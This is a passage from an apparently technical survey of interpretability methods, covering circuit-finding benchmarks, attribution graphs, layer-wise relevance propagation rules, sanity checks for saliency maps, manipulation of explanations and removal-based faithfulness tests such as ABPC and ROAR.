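Activation patching did worse on Qwen than the estimates meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that activation patching tests one edge at a time, while a circuit depends on what happens when many edges change together. A close match with activation patching, like RelP's on GPT-2, therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

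Information flow routes did worse than random edges in three of the eleven combinations of task and model. The benchmark favours methods that use contrast prompts, because it also uses them. The routes also include general-purpose heads whose activations may barely differ between a prompt and its contrast. Such heads take up space in a small circuit without improving its score on this benchmark.

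Mueller and colleagues did not test RelP. Arora and colleagues report that it was the best attribution method on the benchmark, but they had developed the same method independently, so this is not an outside test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. The score depends on what replaces the rest of the model, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that switching between zeros, averages and activations from other inputs can reverse the ranking of methods.

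### Attribution graphs

Knowing which hidden units matter doesn't explain what they do, and many units respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, addresses this by building a replacement model. A separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to imitate the MLPs using features that are mostly inactive on any one prompt. The resulting attribution graph shows how the active features affect each other and the output:

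1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention weights and normalisation factors.
2. Compute the transcoder's features and its imitation of each MLP's output.
3. Add an error node for the difference between each real output and its imitation, so that the replacement model gives the same result as the original on this prompt.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, and compute the direct effect of each feature, error node and input token on later features and on the token scores.
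5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

*Paper of the Day*, by rakaar, explains that all effects between features are linear when these quantities are held constant. An edge is then one feature's contribution to the next, calculated as the first feature's activation times the total weight of the routes between them. The open-source program *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes and draws these graphs for models that already have transcoders.

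An error node shows how much of an MLP's output the transcoder's features failed to reproduce, but not what the missing part means. If the MLP outputs 3 and the transcoder gives 2.4, the error node supplies the other 0.6. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training transcoders, reports that its features explain about 70–80% of the variance on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Error nodes account for the rest, so a graph can look simple because the transcoder missed part of the computation.

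Because the graph treats attention as constant, as the method of Ali and colleagues does, it doesn't show why a head attended to a token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention weights through interactions between features. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the original paper, also reports that features that matter because they suppress an output are hard to read from a graph, and that only about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight.

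The graph describes the replacement model, so conclusions about the original model need to be tested on the original. In Anthropic's best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggests that the model first identifies Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B by applying RelP to the model's own hidden units instead of using a transcoder. They found 257 units with high relevance and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

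They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions support the two-step explanation, but people had selected the tested units because the units' descriptions fitted that explanation. The interventions don't show that the other 234 units play no part, or that the model answers every such question the same way.

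## Checking that a map depends on the class and the model

A relevance map can look convincing even if it would look the same for another class or for an untrained network. Four checks can detect this problem, and none requires knowing which inputs the model used. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing compute.

| Question | Extra work | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
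| Does the relevance add up? | one sum | the rule or the software creates or loses relevance | the bookkeeping is right |
| Does the map change with the class? | one backward pass | the map can't explain why this class won | the class affects the map, or the map is noise |
| Does it change when the weights are random? | a forward and backward pass per randomised network | the map depends little on what the network learned | the weights affect the map, or the map is noise |
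| Does it survive negligible noise? | a forward and backward pass per noisy copy, over many images | the map depends on tiny details of the input | the map is repeatable, but it may ignore the network |

### Adding up the relevance

The first check compares the total relevance, including the bias nodes, with the value that started the backward pass. The two should agree to within rounding, unless the rule loses relevance by design, as the epsilon rule does. A larger gap often occurs because a fallback is missing or the software applies the wrong rule to a layer.

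Passing this check proves very little, because the deliberately bad rule from Bach and colleagues passes it, and so does any image whose pixel values are scaled to add up to the class score.

### Explaining a second class

The second check repeats the backward pass from another class. The image and the network stay the same, so any difference between the maps comes from the class. Cosine similarity is one way to compare two maps. It is 1 if they differ only in scale, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

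Under LRP-0, the small network's maps are (6, −3) for class A and (−2, 2) for class B, with a cosine similarity of −0.95. Under the z+ rule, they are (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.25), with a similarity of 0.89. Both z+ maps put most of the relevance on x₁, although setting x₁ to zero would raise score B from 1 to 2.

The problem is worse in deep networks. Sixt and colleagues used the z+ rule to explain VGG-16's "Persian cat" output for one photograph, and then its "King Charles Spaniel" output for the same photograph. After normalisation, the absolute differences between the two maps added up to only 0.0004. On 200 images, they then measured how similar the map for the correct class was to the map for a random class. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical. SSIM was very close to 1 for one group of methods, which included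 the z+ rule, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

Gibaru and Nyiri ran a similar check in 2026 on 50 photographs, comparing VGG-16's two top-ranked classes. They ranked the pixels by absolute relevance for each class. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 for LRP-0 and 1.00 for every other rule they tested, including alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1. Some agreement is reasonable, since a network's second choice often resembles its first and absolute values hide changes of sign. But a correlation that rounds to 1.00 means the ranking barely depended on which of the two classes was being explained.

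This failure is easy to miss with ImageNet photographs. Sixt and colleagues point out that these photographs usually contain one main object, so a map that always highlights the main object looks right. A photograph with two objects that the network can recognise is a better test.

### Why non-negative rules lose the class

Every LRP rule splits a hidden unit's relevance among its inputs in fractions computed from the forward pass, which is the same for all classes. The choice of class affects only how much relevance each unit in the last hidden layer receives. The fractions determine whether the resulting differences between classes are still present at the pixels.

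Take a layer with two upper and two lower units. The first upper unit sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first lower unit and 0.3 to the second. The second upper unit sends 0.4 and 0.6. These fractions form a matrix with the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and passing relevance down one layer means multiplying by this matrix. Suppose that one class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, another class starts with all of it on the second, and every layer uses the same fractions:

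| Layers passed | Class starting at the first unit | Class starting at the second unit | Gap between first entries | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.999 |

The 0.61, for example, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3. Each layer mixes the two amounts, which brings the classes closer together. The gap is multiplied by 0.3 at each layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.000006.

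Negative messages can prevent this. With the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), each of which also adds up to 1, the gap grows from 1.1 to 1.21 and then to 1.33. The same growth enlarges any other small difference between two backward signals, which helps explain why LRP-0 maps still depend on the class but are noisy.

Sixt and colleagues proved a general version for non-negative matrices. If the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles, their product approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector. The columns of the first matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication narrows it. Once the cone has shrunk to a line, the layers nearest the output can only change the scale of the map, and normalising the map removes this change in scale.

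Convolutions slow the process because a small filter mixes relevance only between neighbouring positions. With 1 by 1 filters, positions don't mix at all, so the columns become parallel only within each position. The class can then still affect a region's brightness, but not the pattern inside it.

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down with the same rule and computed their cosine similarity at every layer below. They called this measure "cosine similarity convergence". They used five random vectors for each of 200 images and tested three networks: a six-layer network trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, a deeper network with residual connections.

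All methods except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and alpha-beta with α = 5 and β = 4 reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For the z+ rule, the median was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. Alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although the proof doesn't cover it, so a few negative messages aren't enough to keep a map dependent on the class. With α = 5 and β = 4, alpha-beta converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and such large values gave rather noisy maps.

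DeepLIFT also keeps positive and negative relevance apart, but it lets one turn into the other. When negative relevance passes through a negative weight, it adds to the positive relevance below. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that positive relevance used only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones. The altered method converged, which is good evidence that the exchange protects DeepLIFT from converging.

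### Attempts to bring the class back

Gu and colleagues noticed the weak dependence on the class in 2018 and proposed contrastive LRP. It makes one z+ map for the chosen class and a second for all other classes together, divides each by its sum, and subtracts:

max(0, R_class / ΣR_class − R_others / ΣR_others)

For the two maps in the last row of the table, (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444), the result is (0.027, 0). Rescaled to the full colour range, this looks like a clear answer, although it comes from less than 3% of the relevance. Sixt and colleagues object that the two maps still converge and that the subtraction only makes their small remaining difference visible. That difference depends on the class, but a reader should know how small it was before rescaling.

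A related method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, subtracts two signals at the last layer instead of subtracting maps at the pixels. It propagates the class signal through that layer's weights and through the same weights with their signs reversed, then propagates the difference through the remaining layers. This makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues expect that additional fully connected layers would remove the effect.

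Using different rules at different depths partly solves the problem. Sixt and colleagues used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomising the upper weights now changed the maps, but mainly by making some regions stronger and others weaker. The details within each region stayed the same. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions just before its output, so the backward pass sends the same signal to every position of a 7 by 7 grid, where a few convolutions are enough to mix the signals from all positions.

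They did not test the common default, which uses the epsilon rule in the middle layers and the gamma rule below them. The gamma rule sends some negative messages, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but a large γ brings it close to the z+ rule. Anyone who uses this default should run the two-class comparison on their own network.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact. A map that stays the same in either test can't help anyone find out what went wrong in training.

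The gradient and Grad-CAM changed clearly, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. The signs of their values became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. Someone looking only at absolute values could easily mistake a partly random network's map for the trained network's. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some of these maps.

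Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that an error in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even for the early layers. Guided backpropagation still failed when they ran the test themselves. They extended the test to LRP and found that the z+ rule and other converging methods gave nearly the same map even when some of the convolutional layers were random. In the small network, the z+ rule sends all the relevance for class A to x₁ whether the output weights are 2 and −1 or 5 and −0.1.

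In a test that takes more computation, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, because its training labels were unrelated to the images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, and gradient times input still showed the digit's shape, although the signs of the values changed.

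### Objections to randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using these tests to decide which method is best. Several of them helped develop LRP, but their objections can be checked independently.

They first show that noise gets the best scores. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

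where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With both variances at 1 and C = 0.01, two identical patches give 1, while two unrelated patches give 0.01 / 2.01, or 0.005. A program that outputs random numbers therefore appears extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may come from this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which also found DeepLIFT sensitive to random weights, suggests a further reason: randomising the weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

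The second objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should give that pixel zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, using five different sets of random weights. In the LRP maps, a lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant each time, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed visible. Binder and colleagues also argue that channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly when the upper weights are random.

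Residual connections add to this effect because they carry activations past a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A map that changed completely would therefore have exaggerated the change in the network.

The result of the test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version, so failing the original test does not always mean that a method ignores the network.

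These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They don't apply when only the class changes, because the weights stay the same, so a map that doesn't change with the class is still a problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) lists proposed improvements to the randomisation tests, including different preprocessing of the maps, different tasks, and sampling to reduce the influence of noise.

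### Maps that align with the input

Zheng and colleagues also offer a single explanation for why guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule all react so little to random weights. They argue that all three methods remove negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the backward signal more similar to the forward activations. The analysis by Nie and colleagues covers guided backpropagation but not LRP, and the proof by Sixt and colleagues covers the z+ rule but not guided backpropagation.

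For example, in the small network, the gradient for class A at the hidden units is (2, −1) and the activations are (3, 4). Multiplying them pairwise and adding gives 6 − 4 = 2. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with zero, which raises the sum to 6. At the inputs, the gradient (3, −3) has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the input (2, 1), while the guided map (4, −2) has a similarity of 0.60.

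Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any rule of this kind approximately returns the input image. They assume less than Nie and colleagues, who required Gaussian weights. Randomising the weights doesn't disturb the alignment, so the picture stays recognisable.

This fits well with the convergence result, which shows that the maps for all classes approach a common pattern but not what that pattern looks like. Zheng and colleagues also interpret the maps as the input information that the model uses for its decision, but the proof doesn't support this interpretation. If an untrained network also returns the image, a map's resemblance to the image is no evidence that a trained network used what the map shows.

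### Adding negligible noise

A map of random numbers would pass both the class check and the weight check. Adding a little noise to the image can reveal the problem, because a useful map should barely change when the image and the score barely change. An edge detector passes this noise check but fails the other two.

In Gibaru and Nyiri's noise test on VGG-16, LRP-0 maps changed more than ten times as much as those from the other rules. The only rule that clearly responded to the class was therefore also the least stable. Its change of 1.5% is small, but far out of proportion to the median change in the class score, which was only 5 × 10⁻⁶.

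The small network shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the sum in h₁ is exactly zero. Raising x₁ to 1.001 switches h₁ on, and for class B the result is:

| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| score B | 4 | 3.999 |
| LRP-0 map | (1, 2) | (−1.001, 4) |
| z+ map | (1, 2) | (1.0005, 1.999) |

Under LRP-0, x₁ changes from evidence for class B to evidence against it. The size of this jump depends on the contributions that cancel inside h₁, so an even smaller change in the value of x₁ would not reduce it. Each LRP-0 map describes the network correctly on its side of the switching point, but a reader who sees only one would draw a conclusion that doesn't hold a thousandth of a unit away.

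The noise also changed the winning position in 2,785 max-pooling neighbourhoods, where any rule can produce jumps. Averages over many photographs can hide these jumps, so for an important case it is worth running several noisy copies of the image.

### Manipulating a map on purpose

Deliberately chosen noise can change a map even if the map is stable under random noise. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed photographs almost imperceptibly so that the maps matched a chosen target, while the network's outputs stayed nearly constant. A photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat, and another photograph produced a map that spelled out that the explanation was manipulated.

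They searched for the altered image x′ by minimising

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the map, t is the target map, g is the network's output, and γ weighs the two aims against each other (it has nothing to do with the gamma rule). Minimising this requires the rate at which the map itself changes, which for the gradient of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. During the search, they therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation:

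softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β

A higher β brings it closer to a ReLU. After a few thousand steps, they tested the finished image on the original network.

The attack worked for all six methods tested, with 100 images for each. The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP with the z+ rule above a pixel-bounds layer. VGG-16's classification stayed the same in every case, and the median change in its output was about 0.001. Results on three other networks were comparable. The z+ rule's good result in the noise test therefore applies only to accidental changes.

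Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the surface on which the output stays constant. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so a sharply curved surface lets the gradient turn a long way over a short distance. In a network with softplus units, the change in the normalised gradient is at most

β · C · distance along the surface

where C depends on the weights. A ReLU corresponds to an infinite β, so this limit gives no protection.

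Their remedy is to compute the map with softplus units and a β of about 1. In the example with x₁ = 1, the slope of h₁ is then about 0.5 on both sides of the switching point instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The smoothed maps recovered the original explanations of manipulated images and were harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted them directly. Computing a smoothed map takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas averaging over noisy copies of the image usually takes 10 to 50 of each. However, the map now explains a network with different activation functions, so the user should check that this network's class scores are close to those of the original.

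### Training a network on its own map

A relevance map is a differentiable function of the weights, so in principle a developer can train a network to produce a better map. Suppose a network tells dogs from wolves by the snow behind the wolves. If someone has marked the animals in the training photographs, an extra term in the training objective could reward relevance inside the marked regions. The hope is that the network then learns to classify by the animal and needs no marks after training.

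An informal attempt to train a network using the relevance measure failed on a small problem based on MNIST digits, because the network learned to score well on the measure without serving the measure's purpose. Once training rewards a certain map, that map is no longer independent evidence of what the network relies on.

The small network shows one way this can happen under the z+ rule. Suppose we add two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x₂), and connect them to score A with weights of 6 and −6. Their contributions always cancel, so adding them doesn't change score A for any input. But the z+ rule drops the negative contribution and keeps the positive one, which equals the contribution of h₁. The map changes from (2, 0) to (1, 1), and x₂ appears to matter as much as x₁. The LRP-0 map stays at (6, −3), because the relevance that reaches x₂ through the two new units cancels.

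## Testing maps by removing inputs

A map can change with the class and the weights and still highlight the wrong inputs. Removal tests check for this error by hiding parts of the input. If the map is accurate, hiding the parts it marks as most relevant should lower the class score quickly, and hiding those it marks as least relevant should barely change the score.

### The region-perturbation test

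Bach and colleagues tested their maps by flipping single black or white pixels. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended the idea to patches of colour photographs. Later papers usually remove the patches in both directions:

1. Divide the image into patches and give each patch the sum of its pixels' relevance.
2. Remove the patches one by one, starting with the most relevant, and record the class score each time. To remove a patch, overwrite it with grey, random colours or a blurred copy of the image.
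3. Return to the original image and remove the patches in the reverse order.
4. Measure the area between the two score curves.

Let mₖ be the score after removing the k most relevant of n patches, and rₖ the score after removing the k least relevant. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is

ABPC = Σₖ (rₖ − mₖ) / n, with k from 0 to n

A good map keeps r high and m low, so a larger ABPC is better. Random orders have an average ABPC of zero, because every order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing an order swaps the two curves, which flips the sign of the ABPC.

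The 2015 test used only the first curve. Its measure, called AOPC, is the average fall in the score over n steps, Σₖ (m₀ − mₖ) / (n + 1).

Many papers instead report "insertion minus deletion", where deletion is the first curve and insertion starts from an empty image and restores the most relevant parts first. *READ* (2026) points out that removing the least relevant 30% of an image leaves the same picture as inserting the most relevant 70%. The two measures therefore agree if they use the same replacement values.

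### A removal test by hand

For the small network, with zero as the replacement value, the outputs are:

| Inputs set to 0 | Score A | Probability of A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.73 | 1 |
| x₁ | −2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| x₂ | 5 | 0.998 | −1 |
| both | −1 | 0.12 | 1 |

The LRP-0 map for class A is (6, −3), so we remove x₁ first. The score goes from 2 to −2 when we remove x₁, then to −1 when we also remove x₂. In the reverse order, it goes from 2 to 5 to −1. The two curves differ only after the first removal, by 7, so the ABPC is 7 / 2 = 3.5.

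The maps only partly match the effects of removing single inputs. LRP-0 gives the correct value for x₂. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 4, but LRP-0 assigns x₁ a relevance of 6 because it doesn't account for h₁ switching off, and the z+ rule assigns it 2 because the total relevance it distributes is only the score of 2.

ABPC misses these differences because it uses only the order of the inputs. Every rule tried on the small network ranks x₁ above x₂ for class A, so they all get 3.5, however much their values differ. A high ABPC is evidence that a map ranks the inputs correctly, but not that its values are correct.

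The rules give different results for class B. The LRP-0 map is (−2, 2), so the test removes x₂ first, and the ABPC is (2 − (−1)) / 2 = 1.5. The z+ map is (0.5, 0.25), so the test removes x₁ first, and the ABPC is −1.5, which is worse than for a random order. Testing only the predicted class would not have revealed this error, so the test is worth repeating for the second-ranked class.

### Settings that change the result

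Two people who run "the" removal test can get different numbers from the same map, because they have to make several choices:

- Score or probability: in the small network, the ABPC for class A is 3.5 points of class score but only 0.49 in probability. A probability close to 1 also hides further rises in the score.
- Signed or absolute order: *MambaLIFT* (2026) ranks pixels by the absolute value of their relevance. A pixel with strong evidence against the class then goes early, although removing it should raise the score.
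- Patches: larger patches need fewer runs of the network, but positive and negative relevance can cancel within a patch. Gibaru and Nyiri add up the relevance in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while Lee and Millan Arias rank the patches of their vision transformer by the highest relevance in each.
- Replacement value: a constant colour can't remove something that already has that colour. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, notes that important regions can look unimportant for this reason.

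Replacing removed pixels with a constant colour can also add new content to the image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) shows an example with satellite images in which a black rectangle made the classifier's output unpredictable. A network may respond to a black rectangle as it would to a lake or a shadow.

### Results on image networks

The 2015 comparison tested LRP, the size of the gradient and DeconvNet on 5,040 photographs from each of three image collections. Samek and colleagues overwrote patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated each run ten times. LRP lowered the score most on all three collections, and DeconvNet came second. On one collection, the gradient did worse than a random order, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between those photographs and the classifier's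 training photographs.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. The gradient maps were unsigned and weren't multiplied by the input, and the test used only the most-relevant-first curve. All five researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper, though they point out that the test doesn't depend on conservation, the property LRP was designed around.

They also tracked a network as it trained on CIFAR-10 and found that AOPC rose with the network's accuracy. AOPC therefore depends on the network as well as the map, so it can't be used to show that one network's maps are better than another's.

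In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues filled the removed pixels by simple inpainting, which continues the surrounding image into the gap. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, integrated gradients lowered the output fastest at first, but the decline then levelled off. They link this to adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network without removing what it recognises. LRP and occlusion (covering one region at a time) did not have this problem. A steep initial decline may therefore mean that a map highlights pixels where changes easily mislead the network, rather than the features it recognises.

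Gibaru and Nyiri published more recent figures in 2026. They blurred patches on 200 Imagenette photographs and measured the ABPC:

| Map | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| gradient times input | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.216 |
| z+ (with fallback on ConvNeXt-Tiny) | 0.431 | 0.216 |
| alpha = 2, beta = 1 with fallback | 0.431 | – |
| activity-weighted alpha | 0.419 | 0.249 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | – |
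| random | −0.001 | – |

On VGG-16, LRP-0 does only slightly better than a random map, partly because its positive and negative values largely cancel within a patch. The z+ rule does much better than LRP-0 on VGG-16 but no better on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the VGG-16 result can't be assumed to hold for other architectures.

Gibaru and Nyiri also kept only the most relevant 10% of pixels and blurred the rest. ConvNeXt-Tiny still classified 47% of the photographs correctly when relevance was computed with the activity-weighted rule, and 41% with the z+ rule.

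The z+ rule's high score calls for caution, because the rule ranked pixels almost the same way for VGG-16's first and second choices. Gibaru and Nyiri note that both tests favour maps that cover the object. Blurring a dog lowers the score for every breed of dog, so a map can score well by highlighting the dog without showing why the network chose one breed over another.

ABPC figures from different papers are not comparable. Lee and Millan Arias also tested VGG-16 with blurring, and their LRP maps scored 1.69 and 1.77, about four times the best figure in the table. The area between two probability curves can't exceed 1 when the share of the image removed runs from 0 to 1, so these scores are on another scale. They also removed single pixels, 1,024 at a time, instead of patches. Maps can be ranked only against others in the same test, and each test needs its own random map as a reference.

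### Missing evidence or a damaged image?

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the holes remove evidence the network used, or because the network handles images with holes poorly.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

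The VGG-16 results of Lee and Millan Arias show how this damage enters the score. Their table splits the ABPC into two losses, each measured as the area between the original output and one of the curves:

| Map for VGG-16 | Loss, most relevant first | Loss, least relevant first | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 2.58 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.87 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| LRP with Zennit | 2.72 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
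| LRP with DynamicLRP | 2.65 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| random | 2.40 | 2.40 | −0.002 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. It scores best on the first column alone, which is all the 2015 test considered, but DynamicLRP overtakes it when the second column is included. Removing pixels at random already gives 2.40, so most of each number in the first column is damage that any removal order would cause. Subtracting one curve from the other removes this shared damage, which is a good reason to prefer ABPC to AOPC.

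The subtraction does not fully solve the problem, because some removal orders damage the image more than others. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates the effect of losing information from the effect of leaving isolated pixels, which are unlike the training data. A noisy map's top pixels are scattered, so removing them breaks up textures across the whole image, while removing a smooth map's top pixels leaves one large hole. The noisy map may therefore have the steeper curve even if its pixels carried less evidence.

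### Retraining after removal

To make damaged images familiar, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most relevant 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

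Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly, because even a network trained on images with such gaps can't recover the missing information. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections and included a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. They created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

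The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random order on all three collections, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did much better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

A map can score poorly on ROAR and still be correct, because it describes one trained network, while ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. If a network recognises horses by a copyright tag, a correct map highlights the tag. A new network trained without the tag can learn to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy may hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that redundant inputs can delay the fall in accuracy.

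Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the same difference. The data have 16 inputs, of which only four carry information about the label:

x = a·z / 10 + d·η + ε / 10

Here z determines the label, and the list a is zero for twelve of the inputs. η is noise that all 16 inputs share, and ε is separate noise in each. Hooker and colleagues ranked the twelve uninformative inputs first, which they considered the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the wrong order looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the inputs.

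They take this as proof that retraining is necessary. But a linear model fitted to these data gives weight to the twelve inputs because they help it estimate and subtract the shared noise, so removing them harms the model. A map that ranked them highly would describe the model correctly, even though it would be wrong about the data.

ROAR also favours compact maps. When the holes are scattered, a retrained network can learn to fill them in from neighbouring pixels, so accuracy falls only when whole objects disappear. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects. Finally, the retrained network can learn to classify images from the shape of the holes. If a map's top pixels trace the outline of a bird, for example, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole.

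### More natural replacements

An approach that needs less compute keeps the network unchanged and makes the removed parts look less strange. Blurring a region avoids hard edges but keeps its average colour and coarse shape. If the network recognises a lake by its blue surface, blurring the lake removes very little of the information the network uses.

Inpainting replaces a region with plausible content. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes replacements ranging from the mean colour to inpainting with diffusion models, which generate images from noise. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model and reports a wider gap between real and random maps than in earlier tests.

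The result then also depends on how a second network fills the gaps. The same paper found that inpainting has to work on whole patches, because scattered single pixels are unfamiliar to the diffusion model too. A good inpainting model may also restore the feature that was removed. If only a dog's ear is missing, the most plausible filling is another ear, so the score stays high even if the classifier relied heavily on the ear.

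With transformers, a third option is to leave tokens out. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, blocks attention to the removed patches and calls this the most principled choice. READ, which explains video models that process tokens in sequence, compares replacing regions with the clip's average to dropping their tokens. Leaving tokens out adds no foreign colour to the image, but a partial image still differs from what the network was trained on, unless its training included missing tokens.

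### How far the rankings depend on the test

Recent comparisons suggest that these choices matter most when methods perform similarly. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout had the best deletion results under every replacement, but their order depended on the replacement. Even when attention blocking was used throughout, the order depended on the measure. Grad-CAM scored better on the area under the whole deletion curve, while gradient-weighted rollout scored better on a measure called Deletion₃₀.

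Different kinds of test disagree more. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, compares the rankings from insertion, deletion, ROAR and ROAD, which usually differ. ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours and needs no retraining. The review also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that beat leading methods on some existing measures. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, which introduced ROAD, also reports that earlier tests rank methods in conflicting ways and can require too much computation.

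Some of this disagreement comes from using only one removal order. Blücher and colleagues recommend combining the two orders, as ABPC does, so that rankings depend less on what replaces the removed inputs. The figures for SmoothGrad and DynamicLRP show how much the rankings can change.

A researcher can also tune a map to the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the ranking of inputs that gives the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores. Its maps show how high a score is possible, which helps in judging other methods. But a high score on the measure used to produce a map isn't independent evidence for the map, so the paper also scores its maps with other measures and other replacements for the removed inputs.

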